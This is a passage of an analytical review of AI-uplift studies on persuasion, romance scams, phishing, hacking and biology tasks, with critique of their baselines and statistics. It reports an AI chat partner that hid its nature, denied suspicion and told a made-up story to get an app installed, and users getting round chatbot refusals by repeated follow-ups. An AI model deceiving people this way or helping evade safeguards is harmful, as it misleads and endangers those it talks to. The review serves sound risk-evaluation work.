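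The ratio also compares the money each persuader added, not the money people gave. Some participants would have donated anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points over the canvassers, and the average gift among donors by 12.9p. If p is the share who donated after talking to a canvasser and m is their average gift in pence, then

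(p + 0.06) × (m + 12.9) − p × m ≈ 14.7

Each participant could give at most £1, and the share who donated cannot exceed 100%. Within those limits, the equation puts the canvassers' total between 28p and 59p per participant. Claude's total would then be about 25% to 50% higher, so a charity that used Claude instead of canvassers would not triple its income. This calculation is rough because all the published figures are uncertain.

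The comparison favored the AI in two other respects. Claude Opus 4.6 had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, so the best AI was compared with the average canvasser. The task was also very different from the canvassers' usual work. Over seven years, AppcoUK's donors had given Save the Children about £36 each. Linch argues that the experiment overstates the AI's lead because persuading someone to give a fraction of a pound may be very different from winning a real donation. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the lead, but it doesn't explain why the AI would do better with small amounts in particular.

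The amount AI adds also varies between causes and settings. In one of the petition experiments, persuasive conversations with AI increased donations to the organizations behind the petitions by 4.9% of the bonus, compared with 21.3% here.

The fourth experiment had no constrained AI, so it can't show whether throughput explains the lead in donations. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping people form a definite plan to give, not in supplying facts. But these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

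### Five to ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated their positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
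|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans, all classes | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI's effect had fallen to about a seventh of its original size, and the humans' effect had become too small for the study to detect. The AI's lead was still statistically significant but had shrunk by almost three quarters. The ratio of the AI's effect to the humans' effect rose from 1.8 to almost 5, but the later ratio means very little because the human effect could easily be zero.

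Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a change lasting months is hard to explain as careless answering or a wish to please the researchers, which makes it a useful check on the whole study. The remaining 1.9 points are a better guide than the original 12.9 to how much a single conversation in January changes opinion in the autumn.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured Americans' views on immigration policy five weeks after they had either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a human advocate. Both treatments had kept slightly more than half of their effect. Someone who wants to influence a vote could therefore hold the conversations shortly before it, or repeat them. Neither study assigned people to repeated conversations on the same issue.

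The donation effect did not last. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Text conversations with paid strangers

All the persuaders in these experiments worked by text. That suits an AI trained on text better than it suits a canvasser, whose skills include tone of voice, eye contact and judging when to stop. The experiments show that AI beats canvassers at persuading strangers by text, a job campaigns do hire people for, but not that it would beat them on a doorstep.

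Chen and colleagues used a human baseline that was not limited to text, and the AI had no advantage over it. Their chatbot was about as persuasive as the three-minute video. In a second experiment, a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and did slightly worse on one of the two measures. Those models are older than most of those that faced the debaters, so the difference between the studies may come from the AI as well as the medium. Still, evidence that AI is more persuasive than expert humans does not show that it is more persuasive than anything humans can produce.

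The persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a friend or a family doctor may have an influence that no stranger has, and that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited. A person deciding whether to vaccinate a child is more likely to ask a doctor than a champion debater, and the study has no baseline for a family doctor's advice.

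Participants were paid to have the conversation, so the persuader didn't have to get their attention first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Including the cost of getting attention, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The chatbot's advantage is much smaller than the low price of running a model would suggest, and Chen and colleagues thought the ordinary methods were easier to expand.

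*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2026 US midterm campaign whose chatbot texted voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. Tadepalli also argues that AI can't have changed many minds, because Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect an election.

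The response rate is more relevant. If the 1.7% of voters who replied had all moved about 13 points, as the laboratory participants did, the average effect on all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points. Human canvassers with the 6.9-point effect from the third experiment could match that by getting replies from 3.2% of voters.

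## Scams and intrusions: human operators and novices without AI

Romance-baiting scams can last for months, whereas a phishing email or a short debate is over within minutes. The scammer befriends or courts someone by text and eventually steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates in Southeast Asia run these scams from compounds and force trafficked people to do much of the writing. AI could replace those workers, or it could help a beginner who has no syndicate behind them. A study of the first threat needs to compare AI with the human operators, while a study of the second needs to compare novices who have AI with novices who don't.

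### A week of messages from an AI and a person

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a replacement for human operators. The researchers enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and 22 finished the study. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added delays and typing mistakes to seem human. The researchers told participants that both partners were people. The conversations stayed platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for the fake investment.

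Participants trusted the AI more. A difference this large in the overall trust score would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. The AI also scored clearly higher on emotional trust and on how connected participants felt. It scored higher on reliability and on a scale of online trust too, but chance could explain those two differences. Every participant rated both partners, so the AI's higher scores can't be due to it having had more trusting participants.

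More strikingly, 46% of participants installed the AI's app and only 18% installed the human's, an uplift of 28 percentage points. Among 22 people, that is about 10 against 4. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test for it, and whether it is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. People who installed both or neither provide no evidence about which partner was more persuasive. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one person installed only the human's app, the figure would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

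The two partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app, while the AI suggested a productivity app. The AI claimed to have helped a friend improve the app, a story it had introduced two days earlier. As in the Harvard phishing experiment, the offer differed as well as the writer.

The blinding seems to have held until participants had rated their trust. Some suspected the AI during the week but accepted its denials. After the ratings, the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The two partners were evidently different enough to tell apart, but any suspicion during the week would probably have lowered trust in the AI, so it is unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

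### Six hours of training against months of practice

The human partners worked at the first author's university and took part as one of their regular duties. Over two days, they had six hours of training based on real scammers' methods, and they also received some feedback from a pilot. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that working scammers have months of practice and are desperate to succeed, since managers punish forced laborers who miss their quotas. The human baseline is therefore closer to a new recruit at a scam compound than to an experienced scammer, and the AI's lead over experienced scammers could be smaller.

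But working conditions in the compounds might increase the AI's lead. Workers manage dozens of conversations at once, which leaves little time for each victim. In the study, participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the person. Several praised the AI as a good listener. Participants may have written more to it because they trusted it, or they may have come to trust it because it kept the conversation going.

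The app request also differs from real scams in who makes it. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, who explained that low-level workers find victims and win their trust, then hand them over to senior specialists who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the earlier work. The study's human operators stood in for these low-level workers, so they are the right baseline for the trust ratings but not for the installation rates, because low-level workers in a real compound would not have made the request.

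Both installation rates are also probably higher than a stranger could achieve, because the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team and participants had agreed to talk to them every day. Many of the people a real scammer contacts never reply.

A syndicate would also want to know whether AI is cheaper than its workers. Insiders said that trafficked labor still cost less than paying for AI by the message, though Gressel and colleagues expect falling AI prices to change this. In the phishing experiments, where the human baseline was a skilled professional, AI was cheaper.

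*The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 34 syndicate insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. It describes ChatGPT as a standard tool for adjusting tone, translating and drafting replies. The study's experiment had no group of human partners with ChatGPT, so its human baseline represents scammers as they worked a few years ago. It does not represent the workers a syndicate would be replacing if it automated today.

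### Novices and technical users attempt a cyberattack

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute measured how much AI helps people with limited skills. The tasks involved technical hacking but no deception. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three multi-stage practice attacks. They ranged from novices to technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

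The control groups had no AI, but RAND's summary of the trial doesn't specify whether they could search the web. If they couldn't, the uplift includes whatever a search engine would have provided. The main finding, that AI helped little, doesn't depend on web access, because a control group without it would have been easier to beat.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
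| Completing the easiest attack | +18 pp | +5 pp |
| Speed, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

RAND describes its estimates of uplift in completing the attacks as generally not statistically significant, but that doesn't make 18 points a small effect. With 40 novices in each group, for example, the confidence interval would extend about 20 points either way, so the data would be consistent with both no uplift and an uplift of nearly 40 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. RAND therefore sees only limited evidence that AI helps novices more.

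Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. When both groups score close to zero, the measured uplift is also close to zero, even if AI helped people get much further. Uplift among novices was largest on the first questions of each attack, which RAND interprets as AI teaching them the basics or keeping them motivated.

The differences in speed were not significant either. They also cover only participants who finished, and randomization doesn't guarantee that the finishers in the two groups were alike. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, the true time saving would be larger than the table shows.

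The trial also tested the chatbots with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Testing with safeguards on is the right way to estimate what a novice gains from a commercial product, but it probably understates how much the same models could help someone who got around the safeguards.

### The same attacks, without the novices

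RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

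Despite its title, this was a replacement comparison. The researchers ran the agents themselves and compared the results with those of the earlier participants, who had up to eight hours. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. This is reasonable because the person contributed so little, but some novices might not be able to install it, and a trial would show how many. Both the models and the type of tool had changed since 2025, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

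AI has since completed much harder challenges. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks.

A newer trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared people with and without an AI agent at penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants by their experience of this work and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code, running a model from DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to test the same network, and experts scored the weaknesses each participant found. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

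| Condition | Mean score | Reached internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| AI alone | 76 | 0 of 1 |

The uplift in reaching internal systems was 50 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 24 to 76. The AI user also scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the best individual score, 158, came from someone without AI. These participants had relevant experience, so the result doesn't contradict RAND's finding for novices with older chatbots.

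How much people added to the AI depends on the outcome measured. The AI alone scored slightly higher than the average person using it, which suggests that many users contributed little. People with AI did much better than the AI alone at gaining access to internal systems, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the combination achieves what neither could easily do alone. But the agent was run only once, which is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an agent that could gain access unaided in half of its attempts would still have a 50% chance of failing a single run.

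AI also made people less careful about following their instructions. Fifteen of the 20 AI users tested something outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 people without AI. This would be a drawback for a company hiring a tester, but not for a criminal.

### Thirty students and a mock phishing attack

Trials that give novices a deception task, with or without AI, are much harder to find. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025), a paper mainly about ChatGPT's safeguards, includes one. The researchers randomly assigned 30 first-year students in India, none with experience of phishing or web development, to use either the internet without AI or AI alone. Each student had to produce a mock phishing email and a matching login page, but nobody sent the emails.

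All 15 students with AI completed the task, compared with 3 of the 15 with the internet, an uplift of 80 percentage points. Despite the small groups, the confidence interval runs from about 48 to 93 points, so AI almost certainly helped. The fivefold ratio between the success rates, which the paper reports as a "400%" improvement, is less certain because only three students in the internet group succeeded.

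The students with AI spent about 3 hours each, and those with the internet spent about 7. Counting the time of students who failed, the AI group spent 3 hours per completed attack and the internet group spent 35.

But completing a mock attack doesn't show that it would deceive anyone. The task included building a web page, and AI may have helped mostly with the code. A student without AI might have written an equally convincing email and failed because the page didn't work. The researchers did send an AI-generated email to 12 members of their security laboratory, and three entered their login details. However, the researchers had produced that email themselves and had no other email to compare it with.

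In the same paper, the baseline changes between the results and the abstract. Mishra and Varshney asked 90 other novices to rate, from 1 to 10, how confident they would feel about launching a phishing attack with various resources. The average was 2.5 with no resources, 6.5 with the internet and 8.5 with AI. The abstract reports a 240% increase in perceived competence compared with "traditional internet resources", but that is the increase over having no resources, and the increase over the internet is 31%. Participants imagined using these resources rather than actually using them, so neither figure measures ability.

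### What a trial of assisted deception would need

Most other deception experiments, including Heiding and colleagues' on phishing and Liu and colleagues' on quiz takers, were replacement comparisons like the romance-baiting study. They show what AI can do in a human's place, but not how much it improves a beginner's ability to deceive.

A beginner with AI will do at least as well as the AI alone only if the beginner can get the AI working. Heiding and colleagues had to build their phishing tool first, and the romance-baiting agent needed separate components for memory, timing and restarting conversations. A beginner with an ordinary chatbot has neither system. This obstacle should shrink as general-purpose agents improve, as it did for RAND's hacking challenges.

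A trial could directly measure how much AI helps beginners. Researchers would recruit people with no background in sales, fraud or security and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Both groups would have the same task and time limit, such as a day to prepare and send messages that ask for something harmless. The recipients would have agreed months earlier to receive simulated scams at some point, and researchers would check each message before it went out. The main outcome would be the share of recipients who complied, since a polished message may still fail to deceive anyone.

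A third arm, in which AI alone writes to similar recipients, would show whether the novices added anything. A fourth arm with experienced human operators would also be useful, because AI could triple a novice's success rate and still leave the novice far behind a professional.

Such a trial would need enough novices as well as enough recipients. If the compliance rate were 10% with the internet and 20% with AI, about 196 recipients per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided their responses were independent. But recipients of one novice's messages all depend on that novice's skill, so the number has to be larger:

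recipients per arm = 196 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of recipients per novice, and ρ measures how similar the responses to one novice's messages are, from 0 (no more alike than responses to different novices' messages) to 1 (identical). With 20 recipients per novice and a ρ of 0.05, each arm needs about 380 recipients and 20 novices. With a ρ of 0.2, each arm needs about 940 recipients and 47 novices, which is still far fewer people than the Braunschweig phishing experiment reached.

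## The laboratory trial: novices with AI against novices with the internet

Trials that randomly assign novices to use AI are rare in research on deception, but laboratory biology has a large one. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use AI and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the AI group did no better on the main outcome.

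Many experts had expected AI to help. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices also did much better on computer-based tasks when they had AI. Neither result shows whether a beginner can do laboratory work by hand.

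The trial had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main outcome was whether a participant completed cell culture, cloning and virus production, because someone building a virus from a genetic sequence would need all three. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had AI.

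The trial defined a novice as someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a norm of 100, and those with higher scores did better at cell culture even without AI. Novices from the general population would probably have set a lower baseline.

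### What the internet-only arm could use

The 76 people in the internet-only arm could use search engines, scientific databases, online courses, textbooks and video sites such as YouTube. They could read discussion forums and social media but not post there. The researchers blocked AI models, AI summaries in search results, email, messaging apps and chat rooms. The participants received no technical instruction and were not allowed to study for the tasks outside laboratory hours.

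The 77 people in the AI arm had the same internet access and followed the same rules, but could also use the main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so participants probably got fewer refusals than ordinary users do. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before randomization.

The internet-only arm represents a lone beginner who relies on published information and has nobody to ask, but who has a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials somewhere in stock. Someone who had to acquire the laboratory and materials would succeed less often, with or without AI.

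A real beginner could also email a graduate student or post a question on a forum. Such help would probably raise success without AI and might leave less for AI to add. The trial's baseline is therefore too weak for a beginner with helpful contacts, which favors AI and makes the lack of a measured gain more striking.

The ban on AI summaries makes the baseline closer to the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework than to the internet most people used in 2025. Participants mostly followed the ban. Four of the 76 admitted using AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

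### The results

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 pp | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 pp | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 pp | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 pp | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 pp | −5.2 to 17.8 |
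| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 pp | −5.6 to 13.4 |

In the first row, only nine people succeeded, five without AI and four with it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18. Active Site also warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

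The difference in percentage points is more informative. Its interval makes an uplift of more than about 7 points unlikely for these models and novices. That is some reassurance against the worry that AI had enabled a fifth of all novices to complete the sequence, but the trial can't show whether AI doubled a small risk.

AI probably helped with cell culture. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold, in a one-sided test for improvement. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks, so this result is only moderate evidence. But participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically in three attempts instead of four.

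### How a wrong guess about the baseline weakened the trial

To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers had to guess how many would succeed without AI. They based their guesses on pilot simulations.

| Task | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, observed | Uplift, assumed | Uplift, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | +5 pp | +13.6 pp |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | +27 pp | −2.8 pp |
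| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | +21 pp | +6.3 pp |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | +21.6 pp | −1.4 pp |

The planners assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production, which gives a 32% chance of completing both. They treated cloning as independent:

0.32 × 0.585 ≈ 0.188

Replacing their cloning rate with the observed 18.4% lowers the result to about 6%, close to what happened. Their error on cloning was therefore large enough to explain the low baseline by itself, although they also greatly overestimated success at virus production.

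Hong and colleagues write that novices without AI succeeded at cell culture much more often than anticipated, but they had assumed a 53% success rate in their own calculation, which was nearly right. The surprise makes more sense when compared with the common belief that cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually acquire by practicing beside an expert. More than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet. The planners made a larger mistake about cell culture when they expected AI to help little.

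With the assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the observed baseline of 6.6%, the researchers estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. They would have needed about 270 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting the planned ratio, slightly more than a doubling of the success rate.

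A low baseline makes a given percentage-point gain easier to detect, because rates close to zero vary less by chance. If AI had added the expected 21.6 percentage points to a baseline of 6.6%, fewer than 75 people per arm would have been enough. The trial was therefore large enough to detect the gain its planners expected, but too small to detect a moderate relative increase in a small success rate.

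Outside forecasters also guessed too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts of the results by 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
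| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from both observed success rates, perhaps because work they do routinely seems easier to them than it is. Yet the ratio between their two predictions was closer to the observed ratio than the superforecasters' was. A forecaster can badly misjudge how capable novices are and still be roughly right about how much AI helps them, or the other way round. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

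### Progress that the main outcome missed

A participant who completed two core tasks and nearly finished the third counted as a failure, the same as someone who never started. The researchers therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and checked how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead on every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

The 21 wins out of 22 are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI seems to have been particularly useful for getting started. That is less worrying than helping people finish, but it could matter if a beginner has more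 than eight weeks.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model. It allowed for differences in the difficulty of the tasks and the skill of the participants, and moved the estimate for each task towards the average, since one task's results alone are unreliable. They then used it to predict the effect of AI on a similar task outside the trial. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right. (The main outcome's interval also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.)

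The model gives about an 86% probability that AI helps with such a task. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is less convincing than a planned one. The 1.42 ratio also can't apply to every task. In micropipetting, 78% of the internet-only arm succeeded, so the ratio could not exceed 1.29 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

### YouTube as part of the baseline

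Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach manual skills better than text. If the trial had limited the control group to written sources, that group would probably have done worse, and AI would have looked more useful.

Participants' answers don't show that YouTube helped more than AI as a whole. The AI arm could choose among models from three companies, so answers favoring AI may have been divided among them. People in that arm also had YouTube, so the trial measured what AI adds to the videos. Measuring how much either helps without the other would require a different trial.

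During the study, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it helped less than they had believed. Those who used it more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Some may not have used it well, since 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

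### Why the result doesn't limit what later models can do

The models tested were soon out of date. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, according to METR, and participants got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, software and users' skill with AI will all improve.

Records from the trial now give a more specific reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a study by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND of participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The study focused on molecular cloning, where participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work.

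The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which implies a 21% success rate in the manual part. That rate may be too low, because many people also requested wrong materials and then used those. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate may have been as high as 12 of 29, or 41%.

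The models had often given wrong advice about these choices, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice could increase the uplift even if novices' manual skills did not improve. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet-only arm. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work.

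### Ten volunteers and the case against significance tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached a different conclusion about how to do this research. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1.

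On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished all three days, an uplift of 40 percentage points. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and laboratory tests confirmed the product for three with and two without. The risk ratio is 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on which outcome the researchers choose. Even the largest gap, 40 points, has a confidence interval from about −16 to +73 points.

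The baseline also included more than the internet, because an expert helped volunteers who got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that this help may have made the task look easier than it was. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who got stuck had to solve the problem themselves.

The Los Alamos researchers conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail what participants do, which mistakes they make and how they use the AI. These records can reveal problems that a success rate would not show. In an early version of their study, volunteers using a model with voice and video repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers using ChatGPT o1 found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

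They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, since AI can't add much if most people already succeed. In the larger trial, 93% of the internet-only arm failed to complete the core sequence, but so did 95% of the AI arm, which left little success to compare. A suitable task must also be feasible with AI, which is difficult to know before running the trial.

Their proposal to divide a task into independent segments is easier to follow. Participants could attempt each segment even if they had failed the one before. In the larger trial, only people who succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Among those people, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the group without AI succeeded at virus production. Nearly half of the AI group's 6.3-point lead in virus production could therefore come from getting more people through cell culture.

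The objection to the Los Alamos position is that policymakers need to know how large an effect is. A company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards can't tell from a list of mistakes whether the model helps one novice in a hundred or one in five. Estimating an effect also doesn't require a significance test, since a confidence interval shows which sizes are plausible.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if forecasters assumed that a repeat of the trial would find success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. These are opinions about risk, not measurements, but they depended on the size of AI's effect, which only a trial with enough participants could estimate.

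Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle to such trials than money, and proposes running them about twice a year to check the faster written tests. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with AI. A trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish 7% from 5%, but it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 15 percentage points over the 6.6% baseline.

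## Biology tasks on a computer: novice, expert and AI alone

AI did not measurably change how many novices completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, but it made a large difference to similar work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and design problems to solve, either with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI. They also compared these novices with experts and with AI models working alone.

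### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

The study had two groups of participants. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, psychology or film, spent two months answering questions from six test sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on two sets of longer design and coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition, usually for a single task.

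"Novice" here meant someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they weren't necessarily novices with AI.

Participants had up to 1.5 hours per question in four of the sets, 4 to 6 hours per task in three others, and 13 hours for the longest task. People without AI could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. People with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

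The alternating design makes each of the ten people their own baseline, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But someone who has just answered a question with AI may not try as hard on the next one without it, especially when paid a flat $28 an hour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased the results.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

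The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure, like the 81% in the GPT-4 debates, refers to odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4.

The scoring also makes the ratio larger. In three of the sets, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the participant picks out every correct one. Suppose a question has five statements and a novice judges each correctly 55% of the time without AI and 77% of the time with it. If the judgments are independent, the chances of getting the whole question right are

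0.55⁵ ≈ 5% and 0.77⁵ ≈ 27%

A 1.4-fold improvement on each statement becomes a more than fivefold improvement on the question. These scores are almost the same as those novices got on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Strict scoring is defensible, since one wrong step can ruin an experiment. Novices with AI also did better when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, but the ratio under that scoring would probably have been much smaller.

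### Novices against novices

The table gives average scores. Dashes mark scores that the paper reports only in charts or not at all.

| Test set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |
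| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best model) |

Comparing the first two columns shows that AI clearly gives more people access to this kind of knowledge. On the virology test, the uplift was about 23 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 35 points based on roughly 60 answers in each condition. Novices with AI were ahead on seven of the eight sets.

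The exception was the 13-hour task, where novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so the baseline was the internet plus the right paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI would have helped mostly by finding the literature, so providing the paper removed most of its benefit. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If the explanation is right, a novice whose knowledgeable friend recommends the right paper would gain less from AI than these results suggest.

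### Novices with AI against experts without it

Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets with expert data. This comparison helps answer a different question, whether a beginner with AI could replace someone with years of training.

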